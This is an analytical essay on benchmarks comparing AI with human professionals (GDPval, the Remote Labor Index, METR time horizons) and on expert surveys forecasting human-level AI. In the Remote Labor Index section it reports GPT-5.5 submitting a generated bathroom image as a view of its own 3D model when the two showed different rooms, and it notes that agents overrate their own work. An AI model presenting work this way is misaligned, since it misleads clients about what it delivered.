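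Finally, the win-or-tie rate treats every loss alike, whether the AI chose an ugly font or recommended fraud. To find out how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost:

| Rating of GPT-5's losing deliverables | Share |
|---|---|
| Better than the professional's after all | about 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | about 48% |
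| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and about 3% of those losses were catastrophic, which is roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. The experts did not rate the professionals' deliverables in this way, so we don't know whether the professionals would have done better. Most of GPT-5's losses were not failures that would matter to a busy client.

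### Why a machine 474 times cheaper saves so little

A professional's deliverable costs $361 on average, based on 404 minutes of work at the median wage for the occupation. GPT-5 produces one for about 76 cents. The appendix to Patwardhan and colleagues' paper gives the cost ratio as 474 to 1, but this doesn't account for the quality of the work or the cost of checking it.

In a more realistic arrangement, a professional has GPT-5 try the task, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. Checking takes 109 minutes and costs $86. If M is the model's cost, R the cost of review, H the cost of a professional's work and w the model's win rate, the average cost is

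M + R + (1 − w) × H = $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

That is only 15% less than $361. If the professional instead asks GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the average cost is (M + R) / w, or about $222. The appendix gives these ratios for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, ignoring quality and checking | Times cheaper, one try and then redo | Times cheaper, trying until it succeeds |
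|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The price of the AI's draft hardly matters here, because the professional's time makes up nearly all the cost. Even a model that never failed would cut the cost by a factor of at most 4.2, because checking its work would still cost $86. The time saving is smaller still, since GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a professional, but the whole process with one try and a check is only 1.12 times as fast.

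On these figures, trying the AI first saves money once its win rate passes 24%, because the work it saves is then worth more than the checking it adds. GPT-4o was below that rate and o4-mini, from April 2025, was above it. AI could therefore save firms money before it matched professionals, because a firm can throw away a bad draft and lose only the cost of checking it. Passengers cannot inspect a robotaxi ride before taking it, which is one reason driverless cars had to drive well before they could be useful.

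Each extra percentage point of win rate saves $3.61 per task, whether the rate is 30%, 50% or 80%, so the average cost falls at the same rate below and above human parity. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and the other figures unchanged, the average cost would be about $141, and the professional's is 2.6 times as high.

Some of the assumptions understate the saving. The calculation assumes that the professional redoes every deliverable that loses, although about 71% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were good enough to use. If a firm redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, GPT-5 would cost about $150 per task, and a professional would cost 2.4 times as much. The review time may also be too long, because it comes from graders who had to read two deliverables. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking the professional's work, although Patwardhan and colleagues say such checks would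 be common for tasks like these.

Other assumptions overstate it. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and Patwardhan and colleagues say they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If nobody notices the 1.8% of GPT-5's deliverables that are catastrophic, and each one costs the firm $20,000, the average loss is about $366 per task, more than it would cost to pay a professional to do the work.

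A firm can cut its costs a hundredfold only if it stops checking the AI's work. If a bad deliverable would cost $10,000, skipping the check is worthwhile only when fewer than about 1 in 110 deliverables is bad. More than 1 in 6 of GPT-5's were bad. So for work with costly errors, the biggest drop in price comes well after human parity. The win-or-tie rate is a poor guide to when that drop will come, because it counts bad deliverables and slightly weaker ones alike as losses.

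### From a human baseline to a model baseline

Comparing AI models with people becomes a poor way to rank the models once they usually win. By the Elo formula, a gain of 100 points raises a model's score from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, but only from about 95% to 97% against one it leads by 500 points. The comparison also costs about $170,000 per model, for 1,980 human judgements at $86 each.

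Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an upper limit among GDPval's advantages, because researchers can keep measuring progress by replacing the professionals' deliverables with those of increasingly strong models.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, took this approach with GDPval-AA, which uses OpenAI's public tasks. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes the first version. Two models did the same task, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged which had done it better. Artificial Analysis turned the results into Elo ratings, which compare the models only with each other. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, 1428.

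Professionals briefly became a reference point again in June 2026. That month, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis reset the scale so that the professionals' deliverables scored roughly 1,000, and replaced the single judge with a panel of three AI models. On the new scale, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 1,494 and the company's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1,748. It lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 962, slightly below the professionals.

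The 494-point lead from the AI judges implies that GPT-5.5 would score about 94% against the professionals. OpenAI's own figure was 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a win. Different settings may explain part of the gap, and AI judges may be more consistent than human ones, which would widen any lead. But AI judges may also prefer work that resembles their own. OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with human graders 66% of the time overall and less often on work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

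By late November 2026, GDPval-AA again had no human reference point. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, but the next two models were within ten points of it, less than the margin of error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* no longer counts GDPval-AA towards the company's main index. Most of the index's weight for office work now goes to simulated projects that last several weeks.

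OpenAI's own announcements also moved away from the human baseline. Its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6 gave GDPval-AA ratings but no win-or-tie rate against professionals. *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of OpenAI's next flagship, includes neither and doesn't explain the omission.

In its own tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, so Astra would be expected to score about 44% against the older model. On the longer simulated projects, Astra was about 90 points ahead. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have done less work on each deliverable, but Artificial Analysis did not test whether that caused the lower rating.

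A model baseline is enough for a buyer choosing between models. The November ratings imply, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5 should score about 82% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But an employer deciding whether to keep a professional needs to know how often the professional would still do better than a model, and the ratings no longer provide that.

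## The Remote Labor Index, which compares AI with freelancers on whole projects

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 did at least as well as the professional on about 39% of GDPval's tasks, but on only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested six AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out work in many steps, in *Remote Labor Index*, and the best completed 2.5% of the projects. A year later the best published score was 41.3%, so AI has not reached human parity on these projects but is closing the gap quickly.

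### From a client's brief to a score

Mazeika and colleagues work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Most of their 240 projects are past work they bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, for an average of $41 each. A project consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and what the freelancer delivered. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5. The average price for the original work was $633, and the median was $200.

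One client wanted a new bathroom and furniture plans for an apartment, and supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The brief asked for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic views and the 3D model used to make them, plus six furniture layouts and plans for the lighting, electrics, floors and toilet. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it as a view of its design. The picture showed a different room from the 3D model, so a builder could not have worked from it.

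Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project passes if most of them say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators may overlook small flaws if the freelancer's work has similar ones, but one critical flaw fails the project.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Nearly every project failed, and two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more convincing. They re-examined every project that the evaluators had passed, and they found no wrongly failed deliverables in a random sample of 50 comparisons.

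An automation rate of 100% would be far above human level. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that the original freelancer had completed successfully. A second freelancer working from the same briefs would surely have failed some of them, though the paper doesn't report a score for one. The automation rate also counts ties in the AI's favour, as GDPval's win-or-tie rate does, so the rate at which AI would win as often as it loses is somewhere above 50%.

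### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

The scores for the first three rounds of models come from the original paper, Scale Labs' public *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) matches them to the competing models.

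| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
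| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some accounts give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of 218 projects gives 16.1%, and failing the other 22 would have lowered the score to 14.6%. The current score of 15.8% is consistent with 38 passes out of 240, so it probably includes the missing projects.

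The early differences are too small to mean much, and Opus 4.6's lead of four projects over Manus could easily be luck. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval is about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2, so the later rise is real unless the two tests differed in some important way. Confirmation would be useful because Anthropic sells the model and published the score itself, though Hinchcliffe credits Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety with the underlying data.

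The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year is a gain of about 575 points by the Elo formula. The best chess programs took more than eleven years to gain that much. The comparison is rough, partly because the agents' tools changed during that time. Another 61 points would bring the rate to 50%. If progress continues at roughly this pace, AI will spend months rather than years near human level on these projects, as it did on GDPval.

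The automation rate also gives a $20 logo and a $5,000 animation equal weight. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only $1,720 of the $143,991 total value, or 1.2%. The projects it completed were worth $287 on average, less than half the average for all projects.

As on GDPval, trying AI first and paying a person when it fails saves money only if

automation rate × freelancer's price > cost of the attempt + cost of checking it

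At Fable 5's rate and the average price of $633, the left side is $100. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, so at that limit the client would lose money even if checking were free. At Fable 5.2's rate the left side is $261, so the client could save money on the average project. For a project at the median price of $200, it is only $83. All three values are too high if AI still succeeds mostly on cheaper projects.

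Demand for freelancers has begun to shift before AI has matched them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that clients' demand was changing as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies gain if people believe that AI creates work, but the findings are consistent with what happened to translators, whose market also changed before machines matched them.

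### Better models, better tools and larger budgets

The agents tested in July 2026 had far more help than the first ones:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 hour by default | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Review | Mostly left to the agent | A second AI agent criticises the work and the first revises it |

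The first agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, well below their limit, so a larger budget alone would have done little for them. The way they operated a computer mattered more, at least for GPT-5. It completed 1.7% of projects by typing commands and 0.8% by using a screen and mouse, a difference of only two projects.

Better testing conditions did not help much while the models were weak. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, suspected that the original conditions had held the models back. Programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, and some agents had to make videos with a separate Google model that was bad at rendering text. But the testers had already installed more software and lengthened the time limit for Claude Opus 4.5, and it still completed only 3.75% of the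 projects.

The effect of the July improvements is harder to separate from that of the newer model, because the July leaderboard lists no older model under the new conditions. Scores rose from 4.17% for Opus 4.6 to 8.33% for Opus 4.8, but how much of that rise came from the model is unknown. The Center for AI Safety found the reviewing agent especially useful, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

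The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 better isolates the effect of the model, because both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, with the same applications, time limit and reviewing agent. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) cost more, and the testers set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them. Most of the rise from 8.33% to 15.8% therefore probably came from the better model. Whether a gain comes from the model or the tools matters less to clients, who get both when they hire an AI agent.

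### Why models that beat professionals on GDPval failed here

In February 2026 Brand and Burnham compared the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, made by the recruitment company Mercor:

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts and revised to be hard for AI | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
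| Typical output | Video, 3D models, designs, audio | Short written answers | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The length of the work is probably not the main explanation. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, and AI did worse on them than on GDPval's. That comparison is imperfect, because APEX-Agents uses an AI grader with a checklist and its tasks were deliberately made harder. Better evidence is that models do not succeed less often on longer RLI projects.

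Context cannot explain the gap either, because the RLI, like GDPval, provides everything the worker needs in one package and allows no questions. Brand and Burnham think this arrangement is less artificial for freelancers, who often start with only a brief. They expect that even a near-perfect score on any of the three tests would mean that people delegate more and check more, not that AI can replace whole jobs.

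Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations of AI deliverables and found poor quality in 45.6%, missing parts in 35.7%, unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others produced a house that changed shape from one view to the next. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and charts made with code. Agents did worst on buildings, games and websites, where they have to look at or use their work to check it.

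A project also requires many outputs. In the apartment project, good furniture layouts would not have made up for a useless 3D model. GDPval's tasks usually require only one or two documents, so less can go wrong.

The RLI leaves out writing jobs, which lowers its score further. The researchers excluded them because AI could already do many of them, so they would have learned little from including them. They also left out work that needs teamwork or conversations with clients, such as tutoring and project management, which probably makes the score higher than it would be for remote work as a whole. An automation rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

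AI matched the better-paid people first. The professionals in GDPval earned about $54 an hour, while the RLI's projects paid about $22 an hour on average, so higher human skill doesn't explain why AI did worse on the RLI. Wages depend on how scarce a skill is among people, and a skill that is common among designers, such as drawing a consistent bathroom in 3D, was unusual among AI models.

### An AI judge that could not see the faults

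Paying three people to judge every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It could open both deliverables in the proper applications and inspect them as a client would. The researchers adjusted how strict it was until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, as people had. Then they gave it the work of two new models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
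|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). But it passed at least 11% of the deliverables that people had rejected. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the room from the right angle to notice GPT-5.5's fake bathroom view. AI judges are bad at this for the same reason that AI workers are.

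The ratio would probably be smaller near parity, because there would be fewer bad deliverables to pass by mistake. If a judge accepted everything people accept and 12% of what they reject, it would report 50% when the true rate was about 43%. At Fable 5.2's recent rate of improvement, that difference might move the date of parity by only a few weeks. It would be more worrying if the 12% kept growing. It was close to zero for earlier systems, and newer models are better at making work that looks finished.

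When a claim of parity relies on an AI judge, people need to check the judge's grades for the newest model, since its agreement with human graders on last year's models is weak evidence that it will agree with them on this year's. This applies to GDPval-AA, whose AI judges put GPT-5.5 much further ahead of professionals than OpenAI's human graders did. AI judges are safer for comparing two models than for deciding whether a model matches professionals.

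### Human working time as a yardstick

METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses people in a different way. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed more than half the time on a ten-minute task and less than half the time on a ten-hour one.

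According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was above 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. The value for Opus 4.6 is therefore about the last usable one.

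This method uses people only to measure how long tasks take, so no score corresponds to human parity. A 12-hour horizon means that a model fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it works as well as a person for 12 hours.

A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't predict performance on other work. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on software, meaning it completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The median RLI project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, so if the same horizon applied, Opus 4.6 would complete about half of the projects of that length, but it completed only about 4% of the whole set.

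The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the RLI results but could not, because the success rates of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time increased. In the formula, b would be zero or negative, so success would not fall to 50% at any project length. GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes across all project lengths and Opus 4.8 had 20, so chance could hide a mild decline, but a decline as steep as the one in software would have been hard to miss.

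In the RLI, a client can't use a freelancer's hours to guess which projects to give to AI, because people and AI are evidently slow at different things. A freelancer may need days for a drawing with hundreds of small details or a long piece of code that a model produces in minutes. Transcribing a piece of music or testing a video game in real time may take a professional an hour, but the models could not do either reliably. Because AI's abilities are uneven in this way, the first human-level system would be superhuman at much of its work, as AI Impacts argued in 2014.

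Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks from June 2026, shows how much the ranking of models depends on the work. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists these results over the whole test:

| Model | Agent software | Tasks passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 24.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Ale Claw | 23.0% | 45.8% |
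| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 22.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 21.1% | 41.0% |

GPT-5.5 passed between 21.1% and 24.0%, depending on the software around it, and Fable 5's result falls inside that range. Neither model is clearly better in this table, but on the RLI Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5.

The test has three difficulty levels, called Near-Term, Full-Spectrum and Last-Exam. Most combinations of model and software, including those with Opus 4.8, passed no tasks at the hardest level, so the overall pass rates come mostly from easier tasks. These pass rates are not comparable with the RLI's automation rates, which measure how often AI work is judged acceptable when compared with a freelancer's finished work.

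AI can earn partial credit for work that isn't ready to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In a smaller attempt in February, AI failed every task. By October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. An editor who receives a chart that meets two-thirds of the criteria still has to fix it before publishing, and how long that takes depends on which criteria it misses.

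## How surveys of AI experts define and date human-level AI

GDPval and the RLI measure how close AI has come to human performance on particular kinds of work. In surveys, forecasters estimate the year when machines will reach human level in general. Recent median estimates range from 2028 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from how the organisers word the question and whom they ask.

### What the forecasting questions ask

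Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It uses the same term but sets a much stricter standard, requiring that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider only whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

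Machines that could do nine in ten professions as well as a typical worker, but cost twice the worker's wage, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition. They would not meet AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than human workers.

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a looser standard, under which machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

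The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its AGI question defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to the Expert level on Google DeepMind's ladder. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two AGI questions, each with four tests that a single system must pass. The tests for the easier question, on "weakly general AI", include a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Those for the harder question include assembling a model car and passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person.

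| Forecast | What machines must do | Match or surpass people? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, compared with a typical human | Match | Not mentioned |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | Surpass | Must be cheaper |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Every occupation | Surpass | Must be cheaper |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Almost all economically relevant tasks, compared with the median paid worker | Surpass | Not mentioned |
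| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation, compared with the 90th percentile | Surpass | Not mentioned |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, mostly of language, maths and play | Match set scores | Not mentioned |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests, including one of robotics | Match set scores | Not mentioned |

Only AI Impacts asks about matching humans on cost as well as quality. Metaculus's questions are the furthest from paid work. A system could pass all four tests in either question without any employer wanting it, and a system that does valuable work could fail the Turing test because it does arithmetic too fast to pass for a person.

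Respondents seem to react less to these differences in definition than they should. Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance of their version by 2060. For AI Impacts' much stricter version, the 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. Researchers who weighed the definitions carefully should have put "almost all tasks" well before "every task", since the last few tasks could take decades. Many respondents probably answered a vaguer question about when AI will be as good as people.

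### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two conferences, and later rounds covered six venues. AI Impacts published the results of the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out that the respondents answered in December 2024. No model had reached human parity on GDPval by then.

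| Answers collected | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

These dates combine the answers of many respondents. AI Impacts asks each question in two formats and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the event has happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will have happened by each of three set times, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. The fixed-years format tends to produce later dates, although both formats ask for points on the same curve of probability over time.

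AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve Fᵢ(t) gives person i's probability that the event has happened by year t. The combined forecast for N people is the average of their curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The date when this average passes 50% can move by decades if only a few people change their minds. Suppose six researchers in ten are sure that HLMI will come by 2040 and the other four give it no chance before 2100. The average passes 50% by 2040. If two of the six join the sceptics, the average reaches only 40% by 2040 and doesn't pass 50% until after 2100.

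Survey respondents disagree widely about when full automation will arrive. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers, pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. He recommends reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a median year.

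### Why every task comes decades before every occupation

In 2023 the surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, does not settle on a cause for the 69-year gap. The gap was 56 years in the 2024 round, and the researchers still didn't know why it was so large, according to Portfolio.

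Chance is not the reason. AI Impacts decides at random who gets which question, and the gap has appeared in all four rounds.

The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question does not. This could explain some of the difference, because a war or a collapse in research funding would delay automation. It could explain all of it only if respondents thought a major disruption was likely. They put full automation of labour at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. They put HLMI at 50% by 2047 if science is undisturbed. If the two events are the same, respondents must give science at most a 30% chance of continuing undisturbed until 2047, because 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Even if their estimate for full automation by 2047 were 20%, they would have to put the chance of a major disruption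 at 60% or more.

Perhaps respondents think that an occupation is more than its tasks. A head nurse does rounds, fills in charts and orders supplies, but also decides which of these can wait when two patients get worse at once. Someone who thinks of "tasks" as only the items on that list might expect machines to do each of them long before they can run the ward. This could explain a gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations, but people are also paid to decide what can wait, so "every task" ought to include that decision.

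The distinction also doesn't explain why the 2023 respondents expected AI to master one task later than all tasks. VentureBeat reported that they expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famously hard problems in mathematics. Yet they expected machines to be able to do every task three years earlier. This example may not count, since hardly any human worker can solve such a problem either. But respondents to the 2016 survey expected full automation of a single occupation, AI research, decades after HLMI.

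A better explanation is that people give later dates when they have a hard case in mind. Before the question about all occupations, the survey asks about several particular ones, including truck drivers and surgeons. It then asks respondents to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated and to estimate when machines could do it. Respondents therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach the question about full automation. These questions don't precede the HLMI question, and respondents can easily read "every task" as "tasks in general". AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking half of the respondents the same occupation questions before the HLMI question.

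The gap in years between HLMI and full automation of labour has narrowed as respondents have put both events fewer years away, but their answers have not become more consistent. Measured from the date of each survey, full automation of labour was forecast to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.8 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

Most news reports give only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* states that its own headline figure of 2059 is biased because it leaves out the answers about full automation of labour. Pooling the two questions, as Adamczewski does, uses all the evidence, but it averages two answers that can't both be right. If the hard-case explanation is correct, the later date is more considered, because those respondents had thought about what would delay automation. It isn't necessarily more accurate, because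 people can exaggerate an obstacle they have just been asked to imagine.

### The latest dates

The most recent forecasts are far apart:

| Forecast | Date of answers | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |
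| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 |

The condition on the panel's dates, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, matters a good deal. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% only in the year by which the experts expect 62.5% of the pre-2100 cases to have happened, which is later than 2050. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

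The panel gives a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed give for HLMI, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and does not require AI to be cheaper than human workers. The panel also answered more than a year after those researchers did, following rapid progress in AI. The two surveys asked different people and used different methods, and these differences evidently mattered more than the definitions.

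The panel's question also depends on what panellists will say, which may differ from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel because it had asked panellists to predict how the panel would judge AI progress in 2030, then presented their answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

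When a survey uses a less demanding but still reasonable definition of human-level AI, some researchers say it already exists. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to draw strong conclusions about researchers as a whole.

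People at AI companies expect faster change than other people do. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers and staff at Anthropic, where they carried out the research. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of the workers. Anthropic's staff see new models early, do work that suits AI, and chose to join a company whose success depends on rapid progress, so their answers are hard to apply to jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

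### What respondents expect after human level

On the milestone view, something unusual happens soon after machines reach human level, and two of the surveys included questions directly about this. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%.

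A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year. Going from 10% to 75% over the next 28 years takes about 4.5% a year. So the median respondent gives superintelligence almost the same chance of arriving in the first year after human-level AI as in the twentieth. The most-cited researchers' answers also imply a steady rate, between 2% and 3% a year. This fits the transition view, although people who choose round numbers for two dates are probably not thinking about annual rates.

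In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The question gave a tenfold increase as an example. These answers imply that the annual chance of such an increase, if it hasn't already happened, is higher early on, at about 11% in each of the first two years and 5% a year after that.

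The same survey presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development, each advance speeds up the next, and progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Only 29% of respondents gave the argument more than a 60% chance of being right, while 50% gave it 40% or less. Most therefore expected machines to transform technology eventually, but not suddenly.

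This only partly supports the slow transition view. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept an 80% chance of dramatically faster progress within thirty years of HLMI, which goes well beyond ordinary economic change. The 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years is large enough to justify planning before HLMI arrives, even for someone who thinks a slower course is more likely.

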